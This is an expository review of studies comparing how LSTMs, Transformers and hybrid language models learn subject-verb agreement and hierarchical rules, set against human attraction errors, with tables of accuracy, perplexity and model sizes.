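GPT-2 and Chinchilla are several years old, so their scores don't show how current Transformers perform. The closest tests of 2025 models use comprehension questions instead of comparing verb forms.

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and 31 models on doubly nested sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", followed by a question such as "Who did the student like?" OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 answered 98 percent correctly, GPT-4.1 answered 90 percent, and people answered 32.3 percent. Some small open models did about as well as people, including Google's Gemma with 4 billion parameters, which scored 35 percent.

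The human score is low partly because of the procedure. People saw each word for 400 milliseconds, had five seconds to answer, and got no credit for a late response, while the models had access to the whole sentence. The question was also always about the innermost clause, and its answer lies in an unbroken string, "the teacher that the student liked". A model could therefore score well on this test without working out what the man or the teacher did in the outer clauses.

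Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tested sentences with up to six levels of nesting and asked about every clause. They used DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded. Without extended reasoning, accuracy fell from about 80 percent at one level to between 24 and 52 percent at six. Half the sentences described likely events and half unlikely ones, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". Accuracy was similar for both kinds at one and two levels, but from three levels on the models did better on likely events, and the average gap exceeded nine points at six levels. The models seem to have relied more on what usually happens in the world as the structure got harder.

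Some questions required a chain of causes as the answer, which may explain why even the simplest sentences produced errors. Examples help here, as they did for Chinchilla. Hardt (2025) found in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* that GPT-4 kept high accuracy at three or four levels of nesting, and according to Amouyal and colleagues it did so after seeing examples.

### Why people make attraction errors

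People make agreement errors in much simpler sentences too. The evidence suggests that the nearest noun is not the cause. Speakers make more errors after a prepositional phrase ("The key to the cabinets") than after a relative clause, even though the prepositional phrase leaves the subject closer to the verb. By contrast, the LSTM that Linzen and colleagues trained on agreement made more errors when the attractor was in a relative clause.

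The leading explanation of why readers miss these errors is that a plural verb such as *were* prompts them to search recent memory for a plural subject. In "The key to the cabinets were rusty", no noun fits perfectly, but *cabinets* is plural, so the search sometimes returns it. The reader then misses the error, or notices it less, and moves on faster. When the verb is correct, the subject already fits and the attractor has little effect. Experiments also find this interference mainly with singular subjects.

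von der Malsburg and Padó tested whether Transformers reproduce this whole pattern, including the cases where the effect is absent. They used sentences and reading times from a 2009 study by Matthew Wagers, Ellen Lau and Colin Phillips, and eleven left-to-right Transformers of up to 4 billion parameters from the GPT, Bloom, XGLM and Gemma families. To compare a probability with a reading time, they calculated each verb's surprisal:

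surprisal = −log₂ P(verb | preceding words)

A verb with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and each extra bit halves the probability. Psychologists expect reading times to rise in proportion to surprisal.

In one set of sentences, such as "The slogan on the posters were designed", the attractor was in a prepositional phrase. In the other, such as "The marines who the officer want to promote", it was the subject of the outer clause, so these were short nested sentences like those Lakretz and colleagues used. The table shows the results when the attractor differed in number from the verb's subject.

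| Verb's subject | Verb form | People, both sets | Transformers, prepositional phrase | Transformers, relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Correct | No reliable effect | Small drop in surprisal in 2 of 11 | Effects in both directions |
| Singular | Wrong | Faster reading | Lower surprisal in all 11 | Lower surprisal in most, but not in the XGLM models |
| Plural | Correct | No reliable effect | No effect | Lower surprisal in 10 of 11, the opposite of what theory allows |
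| Plural | Wrong | No reliable effect | Lower surprisal in 9 of 11 | Mixed |

For prepositional phrases, the models fit the human pattern well except in the last row, where some studies of speech do find an effect. For relative clauses, no model matched the human pattern, and the models' results differed from one another. The Gemma models, which included the largest model tested, deviated most.

Attraction weakened these Transformers' preference for the right verb, but on average they still strongly preferred it. With a singular subject and no attractor, the wrong verb was on average 7.2 bits more surprising than the right one, which makes it about 150 times less probable. A plural noun in a prepositional phrase cut the difference to about 5 bits, or some 30 times. Accuracy scores don't show this effect, and GPT-2's near-perfect scores on short nested sentences could likewise hide some influence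 from the outer subject.

von der Malsburg and Padó consider several reasons for the poor fit. The verbs in the relative clauses were content words such as *want*, which are harder to predict than *was* and *were*. Transformers also have no equivalent of a memory that fades. And their good fit on prepositional phrases may come from copying, since people's attraction errors appear in the text on which models train. The study left out LSTMs, so it says nothing about which architecture is closer to people.

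### Whether human error is the right standard

Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, point out that Transformers make far fewer attraction errors than people do, because they keep every earlier word available without decay. They recommend renewed work on recurrent networks as models of human reading, since a state of fixed size forces some forgetting. But human-like error is a poor test of which network knows the agreement rule, because an LSTM that loses the inner subject might rank above a Transformer that keeps it.

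Failure alone doesn't show that a network lacks the rule either. People do badly on doubly nested sentences, and linguists attribute this to limits on performance rather than to a gap in their grammar. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) does the same. This explanation extends to a network only if something comparable limits it. That is plausible for the LSTM, which stores number in very few units. It is less plausible for GPT-2, because the vector for *man* is still there when the model reaches *holds*, and the error lies in which noun's number it uses.

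The better standard is the grammar itself, with human scores as a guide to how much error is compatible with knowing a rule. For human scores to serve as that guide, people and networks need the same sentences and comparable preparation. A network that beats people under those conditions may still not use the subject rule, since a large enough set of heuristics could also outscore a tired reader. But if a network does no worse than people, there is little reason to deny that it knows a rule everyone agrees people know.

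## Other explanations of the gap between LSTMs and Transformers

On the hardest French participles, the Transformer scored more than 35 points higher than the LSTM, and Li and colleagues concluded that it had learned grammatical structure that the LSTM had not. Three other explanations fit the same scores. Both networks may rely on surface heuristics, and the Transformer's may be better. The Transformer may have scored higher because it was larger and a better language model overall. Or both networks may have learned the rule, but the LSTM may lose the noun's number from memory before it reaches the verb.

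More than one of these explanations could be true. They predict different results when researchers match the networks for size, lengthen the sentences or train bigger LSTMs.

| Explanation | Networks of equal size, same training text | More words between noun and verb | Larger LSTMs, more text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the Transformer has the rule | Transformer still leads on hard sentences | Gap stays about the same | LSTM still fails on hard sentences |
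| The Transformer has better heuristics | Transformer leads on some kinds of hard sentence but not others | Depends on what the extra words are | LSTM improves on some kinds of sentence |
| The Transformer is larger and better trained | Gap disappears | Gap stays about the same | LSTM catches up |
| The LSTM loses the noun's number | Transformer still leads | Gap widens | A larger state helps |

Comparing architectures is a good way to test the explanations based on size and memory, but a poor way to tell whether a model learned a rule or a good set of heuristics, because the Transformer's design could lead to either. Nonsense sentences don't clearly distinguish the two either. When Li and colleagues made nonsense versions of their French subject-verb sentences, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 94.3 to 87.0 percent and the Transformer's from 98.9 to 95.5. The LSTM lost more points, which suggests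 that it relied more on familiar word combinations. But the Transformer's error rate rose more in relative terms: it roughly quadrupled, while the LSTM's more than doubled.

### How unequal the French networks were

The two networks in the French study had the same training text and the same 50,000-word vocabulary, but they were very different in size.

| | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 16 |
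| Parameters (the weights that training adjusts) | 47.9 million | 126.7 million |
| Passes through the training text | 40 | 50 |
| Perplexity of the three best versions | 37.9 to 40.5 | 28.2 to 31.4 |

The difference in size is larger when the parameters that store individual words are excluded. Both networks use 38.4 million parameters to store a list of 768 numbers for each of the 50,000 words. The LSTM has 9.5 million parameters left for relating words to one another, and the Transformer has 88.3 million, about nine times as many.

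The Transformer was also the better language model. On average, it gave the actual next word a probability about a third higher than the LSTM did. Gulordava and colleagues found that LSTMs with lower perplexity were better at agreement, so we would expect the Transformer to do somewhat better even if both designs learned grammar in the same way.

In 2021 Li and colleagues described their set-up as an attempt at a reasonably fair comparison. In the follow-up, they conceded that a direct comparison is "not completely fair" because the LSTM has fewer parameters. They kept the smaller LSTM because training one as large as the Transformer would take too much computing, and because LSTMs had done well on many kinds of agreement in earlier studies, so a smaller one could still serve as a strong baseline. They also wrote that the Transformers captured syntactic information that the LSTM is unable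 to capture, but this is a claim about the architecture, which a comparison with a smaller LSTM can't support.

The point about computing is partly right. An LSTM has to process a sentence one word at a time, so training can't spread the words across many processors as it can with a Transformer. But *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models* (van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen, 2019) reports training 25 LSTMs with two layers of 1,600 units each, on up to 80 million words. With the French vocabulary, an LSTM with the same layers would have about 121 million parameters, close to the Transformer's 126.7 million. The vocabulary in that study was smaller, so training took less computation, but an LSTM nearly as large as the Transformer was still feasible.

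### English tests in which the LSTM won

Three years before the French study, Tran and colleagues found that the LSTM did better than the Transformer on agreement. They trained both networks on the English Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected, and searched the same range of sizes and training settings for the best version of each.

| | French study (2021) | Tran and colleagues (2018) |
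|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Object and participle | Subject and verb |
| Training text | 80 million words, or about 3 million sentences | About 135,000 sentences |
| Vocabulary | 50,000 words | 10,000 words, with a part-of-speech label in place of every other word |
| Size | Fixed: 2 layers for the LSTM, 16 for the Transformer | Tuned: 2 to 4 layers of 128 to 512 units for both |
| Perplexity | About 39 for the LSTM, 29 for the Transformer | 67.06 for the LSTM, 69.14 for the Transformer |
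| Higher accuracy | Transformer | LSTM |

The LSTM's lead grew with the number of attractors and with the distance between subject and verb. The memory explanation predicts the opposite, because a Transformer can attend directly to the subject at any distance. Tran and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained the networks directly to predict "singular" or "plural". In a separate test of identifying the relation between two logical formulas, the networks did about equally well when trained on formulas of every length, but the LSTM did better on formulas longer than any in its training data.

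Tran and colleagues suggest that the LSTM benefits from its limited memory, because having to compress everything it has read into one vector forces it to learn which parts of a sentence matter. A simpler possibility is that the training text was too small for the Transformer. An LSTM has word order built in, while a Transformer has to learn from examples which earlier words to use. The French Transformer did well on a rare construction, but it had 80 million words from which to learn French in general.

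A second comparison on the same English task makes the gap harder to interpret. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) compares its own Transformer with the best recurrent networks from other researchers' earlier work. The table shows agreement accuracy in percent by number of attractors.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99.3 | 97.2 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 84.2 | 99.1 |
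| LSTM with attention | 99.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 90.7 | 84.2 | 99.2 |
| Recurrent network with a stack | 99.4 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 | 91.6 | 88.0 | 99.2 |
| Transformer | 97.3 | 94.1 | 93.2 | 91.7 | 90.1 | 88.3 | 96.2 |

The LSTM's lead is largest on sentences with zero or one attractor and disappears by four. Few sentences have five attractors, so that comparison is probably rough, but the trend is the opposite of the one Tran and colleagues found with the same kinds of network and the same sentences. Differences in training must be enough to change which network handles attractors better.

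The LSTM is clearly better across all sentences combined because most of them are easy, so the overall score hides the Transformer's lead on the hard ones. The French study does not have this problem, because the Transformer led in every difficulty group.

### Varying size and training text separately

If size explains the French gap, larger LSTMs should do better. To test this, van Schijndel and colleagues trained 125 English LSTMs, combining five sizes (100 to 1,600 units per layer) with five amounts of Wikipedia text (2 to 80 million words) and five different samples of text for each amount. They tested agreement on short template sentences, using only very common verbs such as *is* and *has* so that even the models trained on the least text had seen both the singular and plural forms.

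1. Accuracy improved up to 400 units per layer. Going to 800 and then 1,600 made no difference.
2. More text helped unevenly. Accuracy rose between 2 and 10 million words and between 20 and 40 million, but there was no evidence of a gain between 10 and 20 million or between 40 and 80 million.
3. When the verb directly followed its subject, models trained on at least 10 million words were more than 99 percent accurate.
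4. In object relative clauses without *that*, as in "the movies the security guard has are good", accuracy levelled off around 70 percent.

The French LSTM had 768 units per layer, well past the size at which the English LSTMs stopped improving. If the same holds for French participles, a larger LSTM would have gained little, and the difference in parameter count explains less of the gap than it seems to. But the English tests used the most common English verbs, while French participles are rare, and a larger network might store more about rare words.

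van Schijndel and colleagues also estimated how much text an LSTM would need to match people on the constructions where it fell short. They assumed that every doubling of the text would cut errors by the same proportion as the doubling from 20 to 40 million words. On that assumption, each of those constructions would need more than 10 billion words. The estimate extends a trend from one doubling to hundreds of times as much text, so it is very uncertain.

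In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) also varied architecture and data size independently. They trained five kinds of model on 1, 5, 14 and 42 million words of English news, and scored them on 34 sets of test sentences. Only three of the sets concerned subject-verb agreement. Architecture affected the scores more than the amount of text did, with a partial exception for agreement, on which models trained on only 1 million words did poorly.

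| Training text | LSTM parameters | LSTM perplexity | GPT-2 parameters | GPT-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 13.4 million | 98 | 124.4 million | 530 |
| 5 million words | 30.5 million | 66 | 124.4 million | 183 |
| 14 million words | 52.2 million | 59 | 124.4 million | 37 |
| 42 million words | 88.1 million | 57 | 124.4 million | 32 |

GPT-2, the Transformer in the study, had the worst grammar scores of any neural network when trained on the two smaller amounts of text and the best when trained on the two larger ones. This fits the English results of 2018, in which a Transformer trained on little text did worse than an LSTM. Among the other neural networks, perplexity did not predict grammar scores well, so a better language model isn't necessarily better at grammar.

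The GPT-2 result is seriously flawed as evidence about attention because the LSTM read whole words while GPT-2 read pieces of words. The list of pieces came from the original GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on far more text. When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on whole words instead, it still predicted text well, but its grammar scores dropped sharply. Splitting words may help with agreement because many plural nouns then share a visible ending. Both French networks read whole words, so word splitting can't explain the French gap.

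Built-in grammar helped more reliably than size. One network in the study had a small recurrent core of 256 units but was trained on sentences with their phrase structure marked. It matched the scores of a word-only model trained on about 100 times as much text. A recurrent network can thus do well on these tests when its training data marks phrase structure.

### Why BERT's scores don't settle it

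Millière compares the 2016 LSTM language model with Goldberg's near-perfect scores for BERT. This is a common way of presenting the Transformer's advantage, but Goldberg himself warned against it. The small LSTM was trained on a fraction of Linzen and colleagues' sentences, whereas BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words and also received the words after the missing verb as input.

The context after the verb can help even when no word in it is marked for number. Suppose the missing verb is the last word of a sentence such as "The movie that the guards like ___". If BERT's input shows that the sentence ends there, the verb must belong to the main clause, as van Schijndel and colleagues point out. BERT then doesn't have to work out where the relative clause ended, which is the hard part for a network that reads from left to right.

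They therefore used BERT's scores when it was given only the words before the verb, along with scores for GPT, a left-to-right Transformer with 110 million parameters trained on a billion words. In seven of ten kinds of agreement sentence, the two Transformers did no better than the LSTMs, which were trained on at most 80 million words. BERT did worse than GPT in several conditions, although it was trained on three times as much text.

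This comparison isn't equal either. BERT was not trained to predict a word from only the words before it. The Transformer scores also came from another researcher, who tested a wider range of verbs and compared only the two verb forms, while the LSTM scores came from comparing whole sentences. Still, the comparison shows that in 2019 a Transformer design and much more training text did not guarantee better agreement.

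### Newer comparisons on the same text

Researchers have mostly stopped using LSTMs in recent work. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reviews experiments that use language models to study how children learn grammar. Only one of the papers it considers, from 2023, trained anything besides Transformers. That study trained a four-layer Transformer with 43 million parameters and a two-layer LSTM with 38 million, so the networks were nearly matched in size.

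Several recent studies trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same text, and their results don't support a large built-in advantage for either. Two of them used BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in 67 categories, where the sentences in each pair differ in one point of grammar. BLiMP tests agreement, but its overall score also covers many other topics.

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) compared LSTMs and Transformers trained on ordinary text and on text from which the researchers had filtered out evidence about particular constructions. Averaged over all the training texts, the Transformers scored 71.9 percent on BLiMP and the LSTMs 70.4, a small but statistically reliable difference. On the constructions that the filtering targeted, the Transformers scored 68.8 percent and the LSTMs 66.7, a difference that could be due to chance. The Transformers predicted text better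 throughout, as measured by perplexity, but this brought at most a slight gain in grammar.

In *Syntactic Learnability of Echo State Neural Language Models at Scale*, Ueda, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM and a Transformer, GPT-2, on about 100 million words. The LSTM had 54 million parameters and scored 67.8 percent on BLiMP, with about half the perplexity of GPT-2, which had 124 million parameters and scored 58.7 percent. But the networks went through the text only once, compared with 40 or 50 times in the French study, and a large Transformer needs more training than that. GPT-2 did no better than a recurrent network whose memory weights stayed at random values, which scored up to 60.5 percent. When OpenAI trained the same GPT-2 design on much more text, it scored 82.2 percent.

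*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in Transformers, finds that larger models and models trained on more text generally score higher on BLiMP. It also finds that models rank in much the same order across constructions, including agreement, as one would expect if overall quality drives the scores. The review covers only Transformers, so it can't show whether an LSTM of the same quality would rank alongside them.

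Size can also be hard to match fairly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that two-layer LSTMs improved more slowly with scale than one-layer LSTMs. The French LSTM had two layers. An LSTM with as many parameters as a Transformer may therefore be far from the best LSTM for the same amount of computing, and it may be fairer to compare the best network of each kind than networks with equal parameter counts.

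In the most recent of these studies, *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers and LSTMs on 10 to 100 million words chosen to resemble what children hear and read. Even with 10 million words, neural networks did better than chance. The tests covered question formation, which pronouns can refer to whom, and two other topics that linguists have used to argue that children are born with grammatical knowledge. They did not cover agreement. Comparing an LSTM and a Transformer of similar size and perplexity, both with enough training, on French participles or English attractors would directly test Li and colleagues' conclusion. The published comparisons each meet only some of these conditions.

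### Losing the number from memory

If the LSTM loses some information about the noun's number at each word, its accuracy should fall further below the Transformer's as the distance between noun and verb grows.

In the French participle test, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM barely grew with distance. It was 12 points at three or four words and 13 to 14 points at every longer distance. The Transformer's error rate more than tripled over that range, while the LSTM's less than doubled. Longer sentences may be harder for both networks because they contain more misleading nouns.

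Other results also count against simple fading. The French LSTM did much better on subject-verb agreement than on participle agreement, although the subject and verb were further apart. Some of van Schijndel and colleagues' LSTMs chose the second verb more accurately in "the authors know many different languages and have books" than in the shorter "the authors laugh and have books". An LSTM that can carry the subject's number across five words should be able to carry it across two, so the errors on the shorter sentence have to do with recognising the construction.

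In the results that Dehghani and colleagues collected, an LSTM with attention scored 84.2 percent on sentences with five attractors, the same as the plain LSTM, even though attention let it look back at earlier words directly. The LSTM's problem was therefore not a lack of access to earlier words. The recurrent network with a stack scored 88.0 percent, and the stack seems to have helped by keeping the stored items in a useful order.

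A narrower version of the memory explanation is that the LSTM can store only one grammatical number at a time, as Lakretz and colleagues' results on nested sentences suggest. French participle sentences also require it to store two. In *Les offres que le directeur a acceptées*, the network has to remember that *offres* is plural while it matches *directeur* with *a*.

But French subject-verb sentences with a relative clause require this too, and the LSTM handled most of them, so crowding can't fully explain its low scores on participles. The LSTM may have enough memory but not have learned, from a rare construction, that the participle must agree in number with the object, or it may learn this more slowly than the Transformer.

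### What each design can compute

Mathematicians have asked which kinds of nesting each network could handle with ideal weights, regardless of what it learns in practice. They usually study strings of brackets, in which each closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. Similarly, each verb in a nested sentence has to match the most recent subject that doesn't yet have a verb. If square brackets stand for plural subjects and their verbs, and round brackets for singular ones, "The keys that the man holds are" has the pattern "[ ( ) ]".

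A recurrent network has to store the type of every open bracket in its state. With *k* types of bracket and *m* of them open, there are *k*^*m* possible combinations, so the state has to hold at least

*m* × log₂ *k* bits

A model needs three bits of memory to track whether each of three subjects awaiting their verbs is singular or plural. If clauses can be nested to any depth, no state of fixed size is enough. But clauses nested in the middle of other clauses rarely go deeper than three in real language, as *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) notes. The paper proves that recurrent networks can produce correctly nested brackets up to a fixed depth without using more memory than the task requires.

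A Transformer can easily store the open brackets, but its fixed number of layers limits its ability to match them. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that this prevents it from handling brackets of unlimited depth, so Li and colleagues treat the Transformer's success on agreement as still unexplained.

This problem does not arise when nesting depth is limited. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) describes two constructions for brackets nested up to depth *D*. If each attention head attends to only one earlier position, *D* + 1 layers can recognise correct strings. With ordinary attention, which averages over positions, two layers can generate them. In outline, the first layer works out how deeply nested each position is, and the second finds the latest open bracket at the right depth. The memory needed at each position grows with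 log *k*, where *k* is the number of bracket types, but not with depth, which gives attention an advantage over recurrent networks.

Neither limit explains the agreement results. The sentences in these tests have one or two levels of nesting, so an LSTM needs to store only a couple of bits and a Transformer needs only a few layers. The LSTM trained on French had 768 units in each layer, and the Transformer trained on French had sixteen layers. If either network fails on such sentences, it has failed to learn a solution that it could represent.

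Bracket matching also leaves out the hardest part of agreement, which is identifying the noun that the verb agrees with. A bracket's form shows its type and whether it opens or closes. In "The keys to the cabinet", no such marking shows that *keys* needs a verb and *cabinet* doesn't. A network that matches brackets perfectly could still fail on attractors if it treated every noun as an open bracket.

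Transformers and LSTMs perform differently on artificial languages, but neither is better on all of them. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) trained several kinds of network on small artificial languages and tested whether they still followed the rules on unfamiliar prompts. The Transformer did consistently well on languages with nesting, and it extended the bracket rule best. The LSTM was better on simpler languages that required tracking whether a count was odd or even, and the two tied for best on a more complex bracket language. If agreement is like bracket matching, these results favour the Transformer, but the languages have no misleading nouns or rare words.

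### A Transformer against a hybrid network

The largest matched comparison between attention and recurrence does not include an LSTM. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares two models from the Allen Institute for AI, each with about 7 billion parameters. Olmo 3 is a Transformer, and Olmo Hybrid mixes attention layers with recurrent ones. Their vocabulary, training text and training procedure are closely matched, so most of the difference in their predictions should come from the recurrent layers. Li and Merrill gave both models the same texts and compared the probabilities they assigned to each actual next word.

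The hybrid predicted most kinds of words better than the Transformer did. Its probabilities were about 3.9 percent higher for nouns, verbs and other content words, and 2.4 percent higher for function words such as *the* and *of*. Its advantage was smaller for closing brackets than for opening ones, and almost disappeared where the text repeated an earlier passage.

Three controlled tests put up to about a thousand words of filler before the answer:

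1. The text introduced two people of different genders with different roles, and later required the pronoun, *he* or *she*, for one of the roles. The hybrid did better.
2. The text gave two people different attributes, and later asked who had one of them. The hybrid did better.
3. The text opened a bracket or a tag, and later required the matching closing one. The Transformer did better at every distance.

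Subject-verb agreement resembles both the bracket test and the pronoun test. The verb has to match something earlier in the sentence, as a closing bracket does, but when there is an attractor, the network also has to choose between two nouns, as it does between two people in the pronoun test. The results of those tests therefore don't predict which design would do better at agreement. There is one small hint in the results on ordinary text, where auxiliaries such as *is* and *have* were among the words on which the recurrent layers helped least after Li and Merrill controlled for word frequency and several other factors. But predicting an auxiliary also involves tense and choice of verb, so this result doesn't measure agreement alone.

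They also compared three smaller models with about a billion parameters each: a Transformer, a hybrid, and a network with only recurrent layers. The purely recurrent network predicted text about as well as the Transformer on average, but clearly worse where the text repeated a sequence of five words or word pieces, because a state of fixed size can't hold everything it might need to copy. Average perplexity didn't reflect this weakness, and in the French comparison it could likewise fail to reflect a difference in a specific skill.

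None of this shows that a larger LSTM would have matched a Transformer, because the recurrent layers in these models work differently. In an LSTM, the gates depend on both the new word and the network's previous output, so each step has to wait for the one before it. Modern recurrent layers of this type have an update of the form

new state = *A* × old state + *B*

where *A* and *B* depend only on the layer's input at the current word. Without the gates' dependence on earlier output, a computer can combine many steps in parallel, which makes it practical to train networks with billions of parameters. The state is also usually a table of numbers, larger than an LSTM's single list. With suitable choices of *A*, such layers can follow a long series of ordered changes, for example which variable holds which value after many swaps. Li and Merrill explain that a Transformer with a fixed number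 of layers can't do this in general, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. Agreement doesn't demand it, since a subject's number stays the same until the verb arrives.

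## Training data that fit more than one rule

The French LSTM and the French Transformer both learned from Wikipedia, which contains many sentences that simple word-order rules get wrong. A network that does well on hard sentences may have learned the correct rule from such examples in its training data, or its design may have inclined it towards such rules from the start. Scores on ordinary text can't show which, even when the networks are the same size. Researchers can find out by training a network only on examples that a linear rule and a hierarchical rule both explain, then testing it on sentences where the rules disagree. The network's answers then show its inductive bias, the kind of rule a learner tends to adopt when its data allow several.

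### Two tasks with two possible rules

The design comes from a debate about how children learn grammar. Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that reveal which rule English questions follow, yet all of them learn the hierarchical one. He concluded that people have an innate preference for hierarchical rules, though other linguists dispute how rare such sentences are. McCoy and colleagues looked for a similar preference in networks using two tasks, rewriting a past-tense sentence in the present and turning a statement into a question.

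| Task | Stage | Input | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past to present | Training | The keys near the cabinets gleamed | The keys near the cabinets gleam | The same |
| Past to present | Test | The keys near the cabinet gleamed | The keys near the cabinet gleam | The keys near the cabinet gleams |
| Statement to question | Training | The guard does carry the keys that don't shine | Does the guard carry the keys that don't shine? | The same |
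| Statement to question | Test | The guard who doesn't wait does carry the keys | Does the guard who doesn't wait carry the keys? | Doesn't the guard who wait does carry the keys? |

The first task tests agreement. *Gleamed* has the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the network has to work out the new verb's number. Both nouns in the training example are plural, so agreeing with the subject gives the same verb as agreeing with the last noun. In the test example, *cabinet* is singular, so the two rules give different verbs.

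In the training questions, the main clause's auxiliary always comes first, so moving it and moving the first auxiliary give the same result. Training also includes statements like the one in the last row, but only with an instruction to copy them unchanged.

Networks often garble part of the output, so researchers usually check only the first word of the question or the form of the main verb. The percentage of test sentences for which a network gives the hierarchical answer can serve as its *hierarchical score*. A network that always follows the linear rule scores 0 and one that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100, although both get every new sentence right when it is of the same kind as the training sentences.

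### Recurrent networks and trees

McCoy and colleagues trained three kinds of recurrent network, with and without attention, on sentences with a 75-word vocabulary, and reported the median of 100 runs for each. On questions, the LSTMs had hierarchical scores between 1 and 5 percent. The GRU, which is similar to the LSTM but has fewer gates, scored from 1 to 78 percent depending on the type of attention. On agreement, every network that read the sentence word by word scored 4 percent or less.

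Only a network that processed each sentence according to its correct grammatical tree followed the hierarchical rule in both tasks, scoring 99 percent on questions and 94 percent on agreement. Given incorrect trees, it scored 5 and 7 percent.

To test whether a low score meant that a network could not learn the hierarchical rule, McCoy and colleagues trained GRUs and tree networks on data that fitted only one rule. Both kinds learned whichever rule the data supported, with 100 percent accuracy on questions and over 90 percent on agreement. The GRU's low scores on ambiguous data therefore reflected a bias that unambiguous examples could override. Similarly, an LSTM that picks the last noun after training on ambiguous data might still learn the subject rule from Wikipedia.

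### Transformers, trained briefly and at length

Transformers did no better than recurrent networks at first. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, compared them with LSTMs and GRUs on four tasks, with ten runs of each network. On questions, the Transformers had a median score of 0.03 percent, the lowest of any architecture. On agreement, they made the verb agree with the most recent noun, as the recurrent networks did. All the networks failed to put *not* in the main clause when another clause came first.

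The fourth task was to work out whom *himself* refers to in sentences like "The boy by the king sees himself". The Transformers overwhelmingly chose the nearest noun, *king*, instead of *boy*, while LSTMs without attention had a median of 65.8 percent correct. Petty and Frank concluded that Transformers succeed on grammar tests mainly because of huge training sets rather than a built-in bias towards syntax. This only partly explains the French result, because the French LSTM was trained on the same text and did much worse. If the Transformer learned the rule from that text, it must have learned more from the same examples than the LSTM did.

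Petty and Frank used early stopping, which ends training once a network stops improving on sentences like those it was trained on. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, kept training for 300,000 steps. Their Transformers became near perfect on such sentences early, but the hierarchical score kept rising long afterwards. When early stopping would have ended training, the average hierarchical score was under 40 percent on questions and under 50 percent on agreement. By the end, it was about 90 percent on questions and 80 percent on agreement.

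Murty and colleagues also varied the depth of their networks from two to ten layers, and those of intermediate depth learned the hierarchical rule most often. Earlier studies had used Transformers with one to three layers or with twelve, so those models' failure to learn the rule doesn't show that Transformers in general favour linear rules.

### Predicting every word

The two studies also differed in what the networks had to predict. The 2021 Transformers learned only to produce the output sentence, while the 2023 ones were language models that also had to predict each word of the input. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) tested this difference by training Transformers with five objectives on five tasks, with five runs of each.

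With nearly every training objective, the networks mastered sentences like those in training, but only next-word prediction over the whole text gave high hierarchical scores on every task. Its scores averaged about 75 percent on English questions and on the past-to-present task, and about 95 percent or more on the other three. Scores varied widely between runs, and some runs reached 100 percent. Changing the network size didn't raise the other objectives' scores on English questions to the level of next-word prediction.

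Ahuja and colleagues then trained a two-layer GRU on questions. It learned the hierarchical rule when trained on next-word prediction, but not when trained to predict only the output. For this task, the objective mattered more than whether the network used attention or recurrence. They did not repeat the comparison with an LSTM or on agreement.

They also found that one Transformer can contain both rules. Partway through training, one network had a hierarchical score of 30 percent. Leaving only one set of its attention heads switched on raised the score to 100 percent, and leaving on only another set lowered it to 0. They could still find both sets at the end of training. When they added 10,000 examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule to the 100,000 ambiguous ones, they could no longer find a set that followed the linear rule.

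### Which grammar describes the data more compactly

To explain the effect of next-word prediction, Ahuja and colleagues asked which grammar an ideal learner would choose. Such a learner weighs how well a grammar predicts the data against how complicated the grammar is:

P(grammar | data) ∝ P(data | grammar) × P(grammar)

The last term is smaller for grammars with more symbols and rules. They applied the formula to plain present-tense sentences, in which the subject and the last noun before each verb were always both singular or both plural. One set of sentences had 120 types and the other had 12, where a type is a sequence of categories such as "article, singular noun, verb". The table gives the logarithm of the result, and values closer to zero are better.

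| Grammar | 120 sentence types | 12 sentence types |
|---|---|---|
| Each verb agrees with its subject | −1006 | −203 |
| Each verb agrees with the last noun | −1235 | −220 |
| A list of all the sentence types | −5141 | −311 |
| Any category can follow any other | −2355 | −172 |

The last-noun rule is easier to state, but a grammar that uses it to generate whole sentences is longer than the hierarchical grammar. For the larger set, it needs 63 rules, compared with 38 for the hierarchical grammar, which can describe a phrase once and reuse it in several places. For the smaller set, the grammar that allows any order does best because there is so little structure to describe.

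Transformers trained on 50,000 sentences of 120 types chose the hierarchical form of the main verb nearly every time. Those trained on the same number of sentences but only 12 types chose it about half the time, which shows no preference for either rule. This is a correlation across two data sets, and Ahuja and colleagues do not claim that the networks contain a hierarchical grammar.

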